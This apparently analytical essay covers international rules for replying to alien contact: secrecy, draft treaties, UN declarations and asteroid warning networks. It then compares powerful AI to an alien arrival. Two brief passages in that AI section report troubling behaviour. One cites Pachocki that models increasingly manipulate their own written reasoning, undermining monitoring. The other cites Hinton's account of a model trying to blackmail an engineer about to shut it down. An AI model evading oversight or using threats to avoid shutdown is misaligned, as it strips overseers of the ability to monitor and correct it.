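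Wright and colleagues put the most stress on the precedent of ITER, an international project to build an experimental fusion reactor. Its members include the United States, China and Russia, and fusion could be as disruptive as anything in an alien message. They quote Article 10 of the ITER Agreement, under which scientific results "shall be published or otherwise made widely available". An annex gives every member an equal right to the intellectual property the organisation generates.

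ITER shows that rivals can agree in advance to share a powerful technology, but its members had reasons to share that might not exist after a detection. They were splitting the cost of a very expensive machine that none of them had yet built. The agreement covers what they learn together and does not make China hand over a breakthrough from its own national programme. A state that had already decoded part of a message would be like a country with such a breakthrough, because it would have something to lose by sharing. ITER is a closer model for Wisian's jointly run observatory, which countries could set up now, while nobody knows who would benefit from a monopoly.

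### Withholding the coordinates

Gertz favours keeping the signal's position secret, for a different reason. He sees no valid excuse for hiding a detection, but thinks that publishing the position would invite replies from every church and dictator with a transmitter. He also wants someone to screen the signal's content, and gives the deliberately outlandish example of a probe in the solar system that dislikes what it has seen on television and sends humanity instructions for making a self-replicating toxin.

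Under Gertz's plan, the UN Security Council would appoint a standing committee of scientists and policymakers, and only that committee would hold the full data. Linguists might receive the message without the coordinates, and a few approved astronomers might receive the coordinates for further observations. He would rely partly on professional ethics, as laboratories that hold smallpox do, and partly on criminal penalties like those for leaking state secrets.

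Secrecy would be hard in practice because, as Gertz concedes, the astronomers confirming a signal have to know where to look. Most stars also rise and set, so following one around the clock takes telescopes on several continents. Each observatory has engineers, students and visitors, and any one of them could leak the news, as someone did with blc1. An embargo might last for days or weeks, but it is unlikely to last for the years that a worldwide decision on a reply might take.

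Screening would work best for a signal so faint that only two or three telescopes could receive it. Such a signal would also be the easiest for one state to monopolize, and Gertz's committee would itself be a shared monopoly. The 178 UN members outside the Security Council would have to trust that the fifteen inside were not using the content. Screening still makes sense for something like the toxin recipe, because a government that published it could not take it back. The case for withholding the coordinates is weaker, because they would probably become known before secrecy had done much good.

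### When one state holds the source

In case B, a state would have nothing to monopolise, because anyone with a suitable infrared telescope could measure the star's heat, and the heat carries no message. Cases C and D are far more dangerous, because most of the reply to Wisian and Traphagan does not apply to objects. A satellite dish would not give rivals access to a probe, and they would have no 80-year delay in which to catch up. Wisian wrote in 2020 that an artefact could matter as much as a signal. Wright told Cooper that a race to retrieve alien hardware "does worry me", though he considered it a completely different problem from the one in the original paper.

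In Case C, only the company's spacecraft would have a close view of the probe. A rival starting from nothing would have to build a spacecraft and then fly it there, and Japan's Hayabusa2 mission took three and a half years just to reach its asteroid. The company and its government could therefore have the probe to themselves for years. Wright and colleagues argue that secrets rarely survive for more than a few years. That is reassuring if contact means a conversation lasting decades, but in Case C a few years might be enough to take the probe apart.

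The landing state in Case D would find it harder to hide the event, since foreign radars and satellites might well track the craft's descent. But it could close the site. Its rivals would then know that the craft was there but not what the host was learning from it, and few situations would be more likely to produce mistaken beliefs. They would also know where to send troops, though they would probably hesitate if the host had nuclear weapons. A small country without powerful allies would have more reason to worry. It might be safer if it invited foreign scientists in on the first day, because other states would then have less to gain by seizing the site.

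### What governments have planned and published

DW's *Germany unprepared for alien close encounter* (2018) reported that the German government had no plan or protocol for first contact. Answering a question from Green MP Dieter Janecek, the economics ministry said this was because contact was extremely unlikely on current scientific knowledge. The ministry also knew of no concrete cases it could have discussed with other states. DW described the United States as better prepared, but the US Army officer who spoke to Bohlander knew of no American plan.

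However, the United States has published a large number of UAP files this year. President Trump announced on 19 February that he would direct agencies to find and release files on alien life and UFOs. The Department of War's *Presidential Unsealing and Reporting System for UAP Encounters (PURSUE)* (2026) describes a search through tens of millions of records, many of them only on paper. The first release, on 8 May, contained 120 PDFs, 28 videos and 14 images, according to CBS News. Most of the photographs were of objects filmed from military aircraft, and six came from the Apollo 12 and 17 missions. Scientific American described some of the pictures as blurry dots similar to those in earlier releases. *Pentagon begins releasing new files on UFOs* (Binkley and Kim, 2026) mentions a drone pilot's report of an object that shone a bright light and then vanished.

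More files followed every few weeks. The third release, on 12 June, added more than 50 and contained no definitive evidence of extraterrestrial activity, according to Quartz (2026). The sixth, in September, included documents on a military programme that studied aerospace threats (CBS News, *Pentagon releases more UFO files, including documents on secretive military program*, 2026). The eighth came out on 20 November, and a Pentagon spokesman said work on the next was under way (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Publishes Eighth Release of Declassified UFO Files on WAR.GOV/UFO*, 2026). The eighth release included a video of an object near a US Navy vessel in the Middle East and a 1952 CIA report on hundreds of "flying saucer" sightings, 250 of them from that July (Richardson, *Pentagon releases eighth batch of declassified UFO files*, 2026).

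The Department of War calls these cases "unresolved", meaning that the government cannot say for certain what people saw, sometimes because it has too little data. That is far from evidence of aliens. The Pentagon's UAP office covered 319 new cases in its latest annual report, and every case it resolved had a conventional cause, according to The Black Vault's *AARO Releases FY2025 UAP Report Months After Statutory Deadline* (2026). Congress requires this report every year, but the office published it months late.

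The files cannot prove that the government is hiding nothing. AARO's statement *Presidential UAP Transparency Initiative* says that officials removed details of military operations, sensors, witnesses and sites, but nothing about the discovery of UAP. Outsiders cannot check this. Protecting sensors is a normal reason for secrecy, and it is also the reason Michaud gave that an agency might conceal a real detection. The releases are therefore weak evidence against a cover-up and no evidence of one. They also depend on a presidential order, which a later president could withdraw without consulting any other country.

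## Proposals for a treaty or a standing body

Several lawyers and astronomers have proposed international arrangements that would last longer than a presidential order. Most of their proposals are for a binding treaty, a declaration by the UN General Assembly, or a standing committee.

| Instrument | Whom it would bind | How it would come into being | What would follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
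| Treaty | States that join, and private groups through national law | States negotiate a text and each ratifies it | Other parties could hold the state responsible, but a court could hear the case only if both sides accepted its jurisdiction |
| General Assembly declaration | Nobody, legally | A vote or, better, consensus, usually after work in COPUOS | Diplomatic criticism |
| Standing committee | Nobody, unless its parent body can give orders | A decision by the parent body, such as the Security Council | Whatever the parent body was able and willing to do |

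In practice, a powerful state might face no greater penalty for breaking a treaty than for ignoring a declaration. Gertz cites China, which destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile in 2007 and left thousands of pieces of debris in orbit. He considers this a gross violation of the Outer Space Treaty, and notes that other countries condemned China but did not punish it. A treaty has a clearer advantage inside each country, because it can oblige governments to pass laws that courts then enforce against an observatory or a company.

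### Gertz's draft treaty

Gertz (2023), in *Interstellar Diplomacy*, argues that countries have not planned together for the aftermath of a detection, and offers a draft treaty as a starting point. It has 16 articles and a title modelled on that of the Outer Space Treaty. According to Universe Today's *Is Anyone Planning for Diplomacy with an Extraterrestrial Civilization?*, the preamble states that humans "know nothing of the prevalence, nature, intention, or capabilities" of any aliens. It also commits the parties to conduct relations with them on behalf of all humanity.

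*We Need a Diplomatic Game Plan for When We Meet E.T.* (Axe, 2023) sets out the main terms of a proposed treaty. Every party could search for aliens if it did so for the benefit of all humankind, and anyone who made contact would have to tell the UN immediately. A UN committee would vet all communications with the aliens, and the full General Assembly would then have to approve them. The UN could shut down transmissions from Earth to the aliens' home world if they seemed hostile. If they seemed friendly, the probe or institution that had made contact would have the same legal rights as a human ambassador.

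The draft treaty would therefore have the General Assembly decide on a reply, whereas the 1995 draft declaration from the IAA only asked the Assembly to consider taking on that role. A state outside the treaty would still have a vote in the Assembly, so it could help decide what the parties may send without being bound by the decision itself.

Speed is a more serious problem. Gertz thinks aliens are more likely to send probes than to beam messages between stars, and a probe in the solar system could converse in close to real time. Having 193 governments approve every sentence would stall that conversation, so the Assembly would probably have to agree on a negotiating brief and leave the wording to a smaller group.

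Gertz proposes that every party open its SETI, space and astronomy programmes to "intrusive inspection" by the others, to stop any country from hiding a discovery. Chinese and American scientists would receive each other's data streams. According to Universe Today, he complains that the United States already shares its SETI data with China and gets nothing comparable back. Governments might accept inspections of radio telescopes, but they would be very unlikely to accept inspections of whole space programmes, which often include spy satellites.

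Shared data streams are also hard to combine with Gertz's 2016 plan to restrict access to a signal's coordinates, because scientists who receive another country's raw recordings could usually work out where the telescope was pointing.

An ambassador's rights would give some protection to a probe that talks, but they would help less in Case C, where the probe is silent and nobody can tell whether it is friendly. There, states would still need something like the common ownership Gertz suggested in 2016.

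The researchers Axe consulted liked the idea of a treaty but wanted different things from it. Jason Wright said it should encourage listening and discourage transmitting. John Traphagan wanted representatives of all 195 countries to write it together, so that Western powers, particularly the United States, would not control the text. Kenneth Wisian was "somewhat skeptical" that governments would agree to one. Gertz answered that the world also took decades to act on climate change.

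Gertz had earlier suggested two shortcuts. The first is to amend the Outer Space Treaty to ban METI and create a standing committee. Under Article XV, an amendment takes effect once a majority of the parties (currently 60 of 118) accept it, but it binds only those that do. The second is a smaller treaty among countries that have powerful transmitters or the means to build them, such as the United States, Russia, China, India and Australia. Such a group could do a lot to prevent a hasty reply. Its members need nobody's permission to restrain themselves, but they would have no better claim than anyone else to send a message for humanity.

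### What Lyall and Bilder would make binding

Lyall came to think that the rules for detection and for replies should have different legal status. At first he saw no point in making either binding, because lawmakers had more pressing work and no astronomer would be imprisoned for failing to follow a procedure. He changed his mind about detection because some scientists "on the margin" might obey a legal requirement when they would ignore an agreement among colleagues. He proposed a treaty under which states would write the detection duties into the licences they give to SETI projects.

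Lyall admitted that replies should logically get the same treatment, but he doubted that states would limit their own freedom of action in that way. He expected that few states would ratify a treaty on replies and even fewer would obey it, so he preferred a formal but unenforceable agreement among people working in SETI. States have adopted no treaty on replies since 1997.

His licensing idea has a practical flaw, because a telescope that only listens often doesn't need the kind of licence a transmitter does. Licences are therefore better suited to controlling replies, where Lyall expected governments to resist. Conditions on research grants would probably work better for detection duties, at least for teams that take public money.

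Lyall conceded that a detection treaty might fail for the same reasons as a reply treaty. As a fallback, he suggested merging the two sets of principles into one resolution, which would go through COPUOS to the General Assembly. He stressed that it should pass unanimously or by consensus, because a declaration adopted over objections loses much of its effect.

The history of space law supports him. The Assembly unanimously adopted a declaration of principles on outer space in 1963, and most of its content became binding in the Outer Space Treaty four years later. In 1982 the Assembly adopted principles on satellite television by 107 votes to 13. The United States voted against them, and no treaty followed.

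Bilder, an American international lawyer, also ended up favouring a declaration. He gives four arguments for a treaty:

- New search programmes have made contact more likely, though still improbable.
- The consequences could affect everyone, and the UN would bring in more countries and kinds of expertise than the SETI community can.
- Drafting should be fairly easy because the scientists have already done much of the work.
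- Negotiations might lead governments to consider larger questions, such as who should speak for Earth.

He argues against a treaty on the grounds that contact is a remote prospect, that the scientists' protocols already cover the main issues, and that UN involvement might confuse matters or distract from more urgent work. He also warns that a treaty with few ratifications could weaken the principles it was meant to strengthen. This is his best argument, and the Moon Agreement, which few states have ratified, shows that the danger is real.

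Some of Bilder's other points are weaker. He writes that these issues mainly concern the few countries that do SETI research, but people elsewhere would have to live with any problem those countries caused. His confidence in the protocols is harder to justify now that the IAA has dropped the word "consent" from the reply clause. The protocols also do nothing about the large companies that worry Garrett.

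Bilder prefers a non-binding General Assembly resolution or declaration, which could endorse the scientists' principles, set up procedures for international monitoring, and give governments a basis for national laws. He also mentions a continuing UN committee that would advise the Security Council or the Secretary-General. Such measures carry less risk for governments than a treaty, so they should be easier to agree on.

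Even the easier proposals would be difficult to adopt. *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging', and the Need for International Debate* (2011) reports that COPUOS received the scientists' detection principles "without objection" in 2000, but the document it received did not ask governments to take any action. US senator Jesse Helms, believing that the UN wanted countries to report alien contact to the Secretary-General, mocked the idea in Foreign Affairs. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Helms and the Extraterrestrials*, Michaud replied that Helms seemed to mean the astronomers' own declaration, which was not a UN document.

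Somebody would also have to turn the scientists' principles into language that diplomats could adopt. The obvious candidate is the Working Group on SETI and Law at the International Institute of Space Law, but the group is "currently restructuring", according to the institute's website.

### Whether to wait for contact

The Czech space lawyer Vladimír Kopal objected that lawmaking should wait until contact has happened. Chelsea Haramia supports drafting a treaty now, but she told Axe that the right decision will depend largely on facts about the aliens that nobody yet knows, which is a reason to take Kopal's objection seriously. For example, a rule that gives a friendly probe an ambassador's rights assumes that people can tell whether it is friendly.

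States can also make law quickly after a shock. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted a convention that requires early notice of nuclear accidents. It entered into force the following month. One could argue, in support of Kopal, that a confirmed detection would spur governments to act in the same way, and that they would then be writing rules for a real situation.

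The usual answer is that states agree on rules more easily before any of them has an advantage. After Chernobyl, every government could imagine being the next victim, and none had gained anything from the accident that it wanted to keep. After contact, one state might hold the probe in Case C or host the craft in Case D. That state would have little reason to accept a duty to share, though it might have accepted one a year earlier, when it was as likely to be shut out as any other country with a space programme.

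Two regimes that Lyall discusses as models for the Moon fit this pattern. States signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, when the continent was mainly of scientific interest, and set aside their territorial disputes. Lyall thought the system worked well, but saw it come under strain as minerals and tourism gave Antarctica commercial value. States wrote the 1982 rules for mining the deep seabed when some industrial countries already expected to profit from it. The United States, Britain and others were unhappy with the terms, and negotiators changed them to give developed countries a stronger voice and weaken the provisions on technology transfer.

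Kopal's objection is therefore much stronger against detailed rules on how to treat aliens than against rules on how humans should deal with each other. Governments can agree on who must be told about a signal, how quickly, and who may inspect the data without knowing anything about the senders. They lack a motive today, since nobody loses votes by leaving the subject off the agenda.

### Two proposals from 2025

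The Harvard astronomer Avi Loeb and two co-authors published two plans in 2025 that deal with objects from other star systems rather than radio signals. The new Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile is expected to find such an object every few months, and both plans would rate each one on the Loeb Scale. The scale runs from 0 for a clearly natural object to 10 for confirmed technology, and a rating of 4 means the object shows possible signs of technology.

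Eldadi, Tenenbaum and Loeb (2025), in *Advancing Interstellar Science*, propose a Committee on Interstellar Objects under the International Astronomical Union. Its executive board would rate each object within 72 hours of detection. If the board rated an object level 4 or 5, the Security Council would receive notice within 24 hours, and one of three standby spacecraft would be made ready. The system would cost $380 million to set up and $80 million a year to run.

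Before messaging an object, the committee would also observe it for at least 30 days. It would send nothing to an object heading directly for Earth. It would then hold a separate 72-hour consultation with the Security Council, scientific advisers, and cultural and religious representatives. "If approved", a message based on mathematics and physics would follow, starting with a low-power transmission.

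The plan does not specify who would give that approval. If it were the Security Council, a permanent member could veto the message. If it were the executive board, a body of astronomers would decide for humanity after hearing other people's views for three days. The plan is much clearer about who would rate the object and who would direct the telescopes. It nominates Loeb as director-general and a US congresswoman, Anna Paulina Luna, as the Secretary-General's representative, which would not help it win the trust of other governments.

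Eldadi and colleagues rated the comet 3I/ATLAS at level 4, high enough for a notice to the Security Council, but astronomers who searched it for signs of technology found none. A false alarm like this is tolerable, because a warning system that never raised one would probably miss real cases. But if every unusual comet led to a notice, diplomats would soon stop reading them.

The other plan is about what to tell the public. *The Adaptive Communication Framework (ACF) for Extraterrestrial Intelligence Discovery* (Eldadi, Tenenbaum and Loeb, 2025) proposes an International Committee for Extraterrestrial Communication, which would communicate with humans rather than with extraterrestrials. It would approve official spokespersons, run a single website with live data, and send verified information to AI companies so that their chatbots did not fill gaps with science fiction. After alien technology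 was confirmed, a two-minute announcement would go out everywhere at once, with 30 seconds each for the facts, the practical consequences, the human side and the future.

This plan specifies who would speak to the public but not who would speak to the aliens, and even the public role would be hard to enforce. Eldadi and colleagues compare the committee to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but states created that agency by treaty, and it has legal agreements with most of them. A committee under an astronomical body would have nothing similar and could not stop a discoverer from giving interviews. Eldadi and colleagues' most useful recommendation is that countries should negotiate communication agreements before a discovery makes them compete.

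### Asteroid defence as a working model

States have already built a modest international system for one threat from space, dangerous asteroids. COPUOS set up a team to study them in 2001, after a UN space conference raised the issue. Delegates in Vienna were considering the team's recommendations in February 2013 when a meteor about 20 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than a thousand people. The General Assembly welcomed the recommendations that December, and two new bodies began work in 2014.

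The International Asteroid Warning Network links observatories and research institutions that find asteroids and calculate their orbits. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group brings together space agencies that could try to deflect one. Neither is based on a treaty or can give orders to governments.

Under agreed thresholds, the warning network issues a notice when an object more than 10 metres wide has over a 1% chance of hitting Earth. The space agencies start to consider possible missions if the object is more than 50 metres wide and could hit within 50 years.

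Asteroid 2024 YR4 tested this process. A telescope in Chile detected it in late December 2024, and within a month its chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032 had passed 1%. Astronomers estimated that it was 40 to 90 metres wide. The network issued its notice on 29 January 2025, and the UN's space office informed governments. The space agencies discussed the asteroid in Vienna in early February and chose to keep watching, since it was too early to recommend a mission. The estimated chance of impact rose to about 3% on 18 February, then dropped almost to zero within a week as new observations made the orbit more certain.

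NASA had already communicated with the public in this way about the asteroid Apophis in December 2004, as Eldadi and colleagues describe. On 23 December it announced a 1-in-300 chance of impact, and the next day it raised this to about 1 in 60, while explaining that new data would very probably rule an impact out. New data did rule it out on 27 December.

Much of the system for asteroid warnings could carry over to alien contact. Asteroid astronomers pool their observations, and separate groups calculate the risk from the same data, so no country has to trust another's announcement. Astronomers and governments also know whom to call. A network for alien contact could work the same way, with a named person at each major observatory and foreign ministry, and it wouldn't need a new treaty. COPUOS could endorse it by consensus, as it did the asteroid network.

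A threshold would be especially useful in Case B, where confirmation might never come. A network could notify governments once independent teams put the probability of alien industry above an agreed level. Their estimates would be much less reliable than those for an asteroid impact, which come from measured positions and well-understood physics. The probability that strange heat comes from alien industry depends heavily on how likely people thought aliens were beforehand, so two careful teams could look at the same star and reach estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand.

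The larger difference is that everyone wants an asteroid to miss. Governments might still disagree about how to deflect it, because a failed attempt could move the impact from one country to another, and the advisory group leaves that decision to states. After a detection, by contrast, some governments would want to reply, others would want silence, and a few might want to keep what they had learned to themselves. A warning network could get the news to all of them on the same day, but they would still need a separate agreement on who may reply.

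## How far powerful AI resembles an alien arrival

Nobody has detected aliens, so governments have had little reason to decide who may reply to them. Some scientists and writers think another non-human intelligence will arrive much sooner, because companies are building it. They compare powerful AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems and their expected successors) to an alien arrival, mostly to argue that the world should prepare.

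### Who makes the comparison

The best-known version of the comparison appeared in 2014 in *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, an article in The Independent by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They wrote that if a superior alien civilisation sent a message saying "We'll arrive in a few decades", humanity would probably not reply, "OK, call us when you get here – we'll leave the lights on". Yet they thought it was treating AI more or less that way. They complained that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was seriously studying the risks.

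Russell told the story again in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In that version, which Henshall describes in a profile for TIME, the aliens email humanity to say they will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and they receive an out-of-office reply. In March 2023, Russell and more than 30,000 other people signed an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. He told Henshall that "humanity returned to the office" at the end of that month, and he found governments much more receptive after the letter.

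The historian Yuval Noah Harari compares AI to an alien arrival to describe a loss of human power. He told a London audience that people would be terrified if he announced that an alien species would land in five years and might cure cancer, but would take control of the world away from humans. He said they are already in that situation, except that the threat is "coming from California" (Taylor, *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat*, 2023). At Davos in January 2026, he compared AI to immigration instead, describing millions of "AI immigrants" who need no visas and will probably be loyal to a company or government in the United States or China (transcript in Digital Watch, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, 2026). He asked the leaders present whether their countries would recognise AIs as legal persons, and what they would do if another country did so first.

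Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize after pioneering the neural networks behind modern AI, describes AI as aliens that have already landed. He told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that people have not noticed because "they speak very good English". He has argued that people should be as concerned as if a telescope had spotted an invasion fleet, according to keenon's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton warns that We're Creating 'Alien Beings'*. In Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he called for international institutes to study how to make AI benevolent.

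People who run AI companies now use the comparison too. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist of OpenAI, says he wants companies' voluntary safety commitments to become widely mandatory, with auditors, government agencies or international bodies enforcing them. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, opens his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* with the scene in *Contact* where a panel interviews an astronomer who may represent humanity to the aliens. He then imagines that 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate, appear somewhere on Earth in about 2027, and asks what a national security adviser should worry about. He recommends that governments start with limited rules and tighten them if the evidence of danger gets stronger.

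None of these five people uses the comparison to argue that a single body should decide for humanity. Harari addresses his question to each country separately, and Amodei addresses his to an official of one state.

### From resemblance to authority

The comparison could still support an argument about who should decide. Assembled from its authors' claims, though none of them sets it out this way, the argument would be:

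1. Alien contact and powerful AI both bring people face to face with a non-human intelligence that may exceed their own.
2. Neither event has a precedent.
3. Either one could affect everyone.
4. A body that represents everyone should decide about any unprecedented event that could affect everyone.

It would follow that both need a decision by such a body.

The claim about intelligence is sound as far as ability goes. Gertz points out that humans have been able to send and receive interstellar signals for less than a century, so any civilisation they detect is almost certainly much older. In *Automation Without Understanding*, Park (2026) describes how an OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Pachocki says an AI does not have to beat humans at everything to be very useful or very dangerous.

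But "alien" can mean more than "very able". *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) separates several meanings. An AI might have strange goals, or it might produce ideas that humans were unlikely to think of but can follow once they see them. It might also rely on distinctions for which humans have no concept. Researchers could locate such a distinction inside the model and measure its effects without being able to say what it meant. Whether today's models contain any is an open question. There is also evidence that models resemble humans in some ways. Amodei reports that they pick up a vast range of humanlike motivations from the human writing they learn from. Beings from another star would not have learned from human writing unless they had received transmissions from Earth.

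Hinton says that people have no experience of dealing with things smarter than themselves. That applies to both AI and aliens, but people do have experience of governing dangerous technologies. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on the legal status of AI, draws its analogies from the treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, and mentions proposals for an AI body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. People can study how those treaties have worked, but have no such record for an alien arrival. Wright and colleagues quote a warning from a NASA-sponsored report of the early 1990s against relying too heavily on historical encounters to predict reactions to alien contact. Using an imaginary encounter to predict what AI will do calls for even more caution.

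Either event could affect everyone, although the unexplained heat in Case B might change little outside astronomy. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought that believes activating a superintelligent AI, one far beyond human ability, could be irreversible. On this view, if its makers had not first solved alignment (getting an AI to act as humans would want), nobody could ever regain control of it. A reply to an alien signal would also be irreversible, though its effects might take decades to arrive.

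The argument is weakest where it moves from "this affects everyone" to "a body representing everyone should decide". American interest rates affect almost every country, and few people think a world assembly should set them. The case for a common decision is much stronger when the harm could be enormous and permanent, but there also has to be a reasonably clear question to decide. Whether anyone should reply to a signal from another star is such a question, while AI raises thousands, from what data to train on to whether a hospital should trust a diagnosis. A world body might reasonably decide whether anyone may build a system above some level of danger, but it would be a poor judge of most of the other questions.

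### Made on Earth, by people who could stop

AI exists only because people keep building it, whereas whoever sent the signal in Case A exists regardless of what humans do. Livio (2015), in *Intelligent Machines*, noted that Hawking's warnings about aliens and about AI, taken together, could imply that humanity should neither look for advanced civilisations nor try to build superior machines. Following that advice would prevent the planned machines from existing but would not affect whether aliens exist.

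This suggests that building AI is more like sending messages to aliens (METI) than like detecting them. With both AI and METI, a few people choose to bring about an encounter whose risks everyone else would share, and one group's misjudgment may be enough to cause harm. Russell's story would fit AI better if humanity had invited the aliens and several companies were competing to get them here first.

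Humans are also still in charge, at least formally. OpenAI stressed in September that people "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems", Fortune (2026) reported. More than half of the successful tasks that took its AI agents between four and eight hours needed human help. No one would have comparable control over an alien craft that was about to land. For most people, however, "human control" of AI means control by strangers at a few companies, so they may feel little more in control of AI than they would of the craft.

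Pachocki worries that even those strangers may lose control of the models. OpenAI checks its models mainly by reading the reasoning they write out before they answer, and he says the company can rely on this less and less. One cause is that the models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning. The alien comparison is therefore best understood as a forecast about AI that could be wrong. The 2014 article similarly said that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it and its long-term impact on "whether it can be controlled at all".

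People can also hand control over voluntarily. Park thinks the real "first-contact problem" is that institutions gradually get used to making serious decisions on advice whose logic nobody can inspect. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) examines how humans could judge an authority far more capable than they are. It tests six criteria on existing institutions before applying them to an imagined superintelligent one. First contact might eventually raise the same problem, but institutions such as banks are already using AI.

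### Many releases and no obvious first day

Officials facing a landing like the one in Case D get only one try. AI companies release new models several times a year, so governments can watch what goes wrong and change the rules. This advantage is real but limited. Pachocki writes that the values an AI learned in training can fail to carry over to unfamiliar situations, and more capable models meet more such situations. Good behaviour by one model is therefore only modest evidence that its successor will behave well.

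Contact might also have no clear beginning, as in Case B, which makes the contrast between one encounter and many releases less sharp. Even in Case A, Garrett expects people to recognise a message in stages. They might first notice structure in the signal, then recover a string of symbols, and only much later work out what the symbols meant. At any stage, the apparent structure could turn out to be an equipment fault.

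AI has no agreed arrival date either. Amodei describes a smooth increase in ability that continued for years while public opinion swung between excitement and disappointment. People who expect a sudden loss of control believe there will be a decisive moment, but they might not recognise it until it had passed. A rule that takes effect "on arrival" would therefore be as hard to apply to AI as to the heat in Case B, and many important decisions might come before everyone agreed that anything had arrived.

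### Many copies and many owners

The signal in Case A has one source, and people could at least try to negotiate with whoever is there. With powerful AI, there would be no single party to negotiate with. Amodei expects a developer to be able to run millions of copies of a model, each working at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed, on separate tasks or together. Hinton adds that identical copies can learn from different data and then share what they have learned, which humans cannot do. Rival companies in rival countries would also be running millions of copies of their own models.

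Amodei's description of powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" can mislead about who could make binding promises. A country normally has a government that can sign a treaty and keep its citizens to it, but a promise from one copy of a model would not bind the other copies, let alone a competitor's model. Only the developers and the states with jurisdiction over them could make binding promises. In this respect AI should be easier to govern than alien contact, since all the parties needed for an agreement are human and can be located.

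### Less time and more money

In Russell's analogy, the aliens say when they will arrive, but AI developers cannot give a date for powerful AI. The aliens' notice was "a few decades" in the 2014 version and 30 to 50 years in the 2019 book. In January 2026, Amodei thought powerful AI might be only one or two years away, or considerably further off. The timescales for alien contact vary much more, from hours in Case D to 80 years for a single exchange in Case A.

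The effects of waiting also differ. Five years of consultation would do little harm in Case A, but a five-year halt in AI development would delay any medical benefits. If only some developers stopped, the others would overtake them. Pachocki says the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is that people will need them to defend against dangerous AI built by others. That is a serious reason, but every competitor can give it, so it could also prolong a race that all of them would prefer to slow down.

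The most important difference may be who profits. SETI depends largely on donations, and nobody earns money from an alien arrival before it happens. AI companies already sell their product, and states are reluctant to miss out on its benefits. *From Slaves to Synths?* identifies this as a collective action problem. Anyone who wants to slow AI down therefore faces well-funded opponents, while only a few astronomers and enthusiasts would at first object to a ban on replying to aliens. This difference would shrink if an alien message contained useful engineering knowledge, and Garrett points to the competition over AI as a familiar example of what might follow.

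Amodei and Pachocki have a financial interest too. Calling their own product an alien mind makes it sound impressive, so a sceptic could take the comparison as advertising. That explanation fits Pachocki less well, because he also writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common.

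### The case for treating AI as a normal technology

Many critics think the alien comparison is wrong because known companies build AI out of human writing, in places that already have courts, regulators and laws on negligence, contracts and privacy. Even Harari's line about California supports their point, since California has a legislature. Park notes that the leading models learned from textbooks, papers and lecture notes that came largely from universities and public research. That gives the public a claim to a say in how companies use the models, which it would not have with an alien probe.

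In 2025 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI is a "normal technology", like electricity and the internet, and objected to treating it like a separate species. They expected its effects to spread over decades, because organisations change slowly, and favoured policies that make society more resilient over drastic measures against a hypothetical superintelligence. The same year, an interviewer put to Hinton a related view held by Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, that language models are useful tools and someone would have to design bad intentions into them. Hinton answered that a model had tried to blackmail an engineer who was about to switch it off, although nobody had trained it to do so.

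Some of the sceptics' claims look less convincing now. According to Taylor, Nick Clegg, then an executive at Meta, called language models "quite stupid" in 2023. Less than three years later, one of them disproved Erdős's conjecture. Nor does the fact that humans build AI mean that they understand it. Pachocki says AI is "grown more than designed", since developers repeat a simple training step an enormous number of times and then study the result much as neuroscientists study a brain.

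The legal half of the critics' case still holds. Hinton likes to compare today's AI to a tiger cub, and the comparison helps his opponents more than he may intend. Under English law, a tiger's keeper is liable for the harm it does, however careful the keeper was and whether or not anyone understands the tiger's mind. A legislature could treat the developer of a dangerous AI in the same way. But liability works only if someone is left to sue and the defendant can afford to pay, so it suits a faulty medical chatbot much better than the catastrophes Russell and Hinton mainly fear.

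### If the aliens are machines

The two subjects would overlap if any aliens humanity encounters are themselves AI. *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* takes up the historian Steven Dick's suggestion that machines may be the predominant intelligence in the universe. Dick reasoned that a long-lived civilisation will improve its intelligence if it can, and will eventually move beyond biology. Crawford avoids the phrase "extraterrestrial life" partly because non-biological entities might outnumber the species that first built them.

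*Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) estimated whether alien intelligence is more likely to be artificial or biological. In one scenario, the chance that detectable artificial intelligence dominates the Galaxy was 3.5%, against 1.5% for biological intelligence, which leaves about 95% for neither. The model counts a galaxy as artificial whenever it contains enough machines to detect, however many biological civilisations it has, and this biases the result towards artificial intelligence. It is reasonable to expect that alien intelligence would be artificial, but nobody has any evidence for this yet.

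The possibility that the alien is itself a machine matters most for Cases C and D. The probe on the asteroid may be the alien, still working or able to wake long after its makers have died out. If the visitor in Case D were a machine, officials would be more tempted to class it as an object, and the state's answer to Harari's question might decide its legal status. If a parliament had declared that no AI system can ever be a legal person, to stop companies from shifting liability to their products, a court might have to apply that law to a visitor from another star, even though no legislator had imagined one. None of the writers on AI personhood mentioned here discusses this problem, but legislators could easily add a one-line exception.

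In Case A, the signal itself could contain an AI. Garrett cites the writer McConnell's suggestion that a message might carry software, in effect another civilisation's language model, which would be both valuable and unpredictable. In a 2018 paper, Hippke and Learned argued that nobody could be certain of making such a message safe, and that it might pose a serious risk. Garrett would rather handle the message carefully than refuse to read it. Whoever decided whether to run the program would face much the same choice as an AI developer deciding whether to switch on a new model, but without knowing who had trained it or why.

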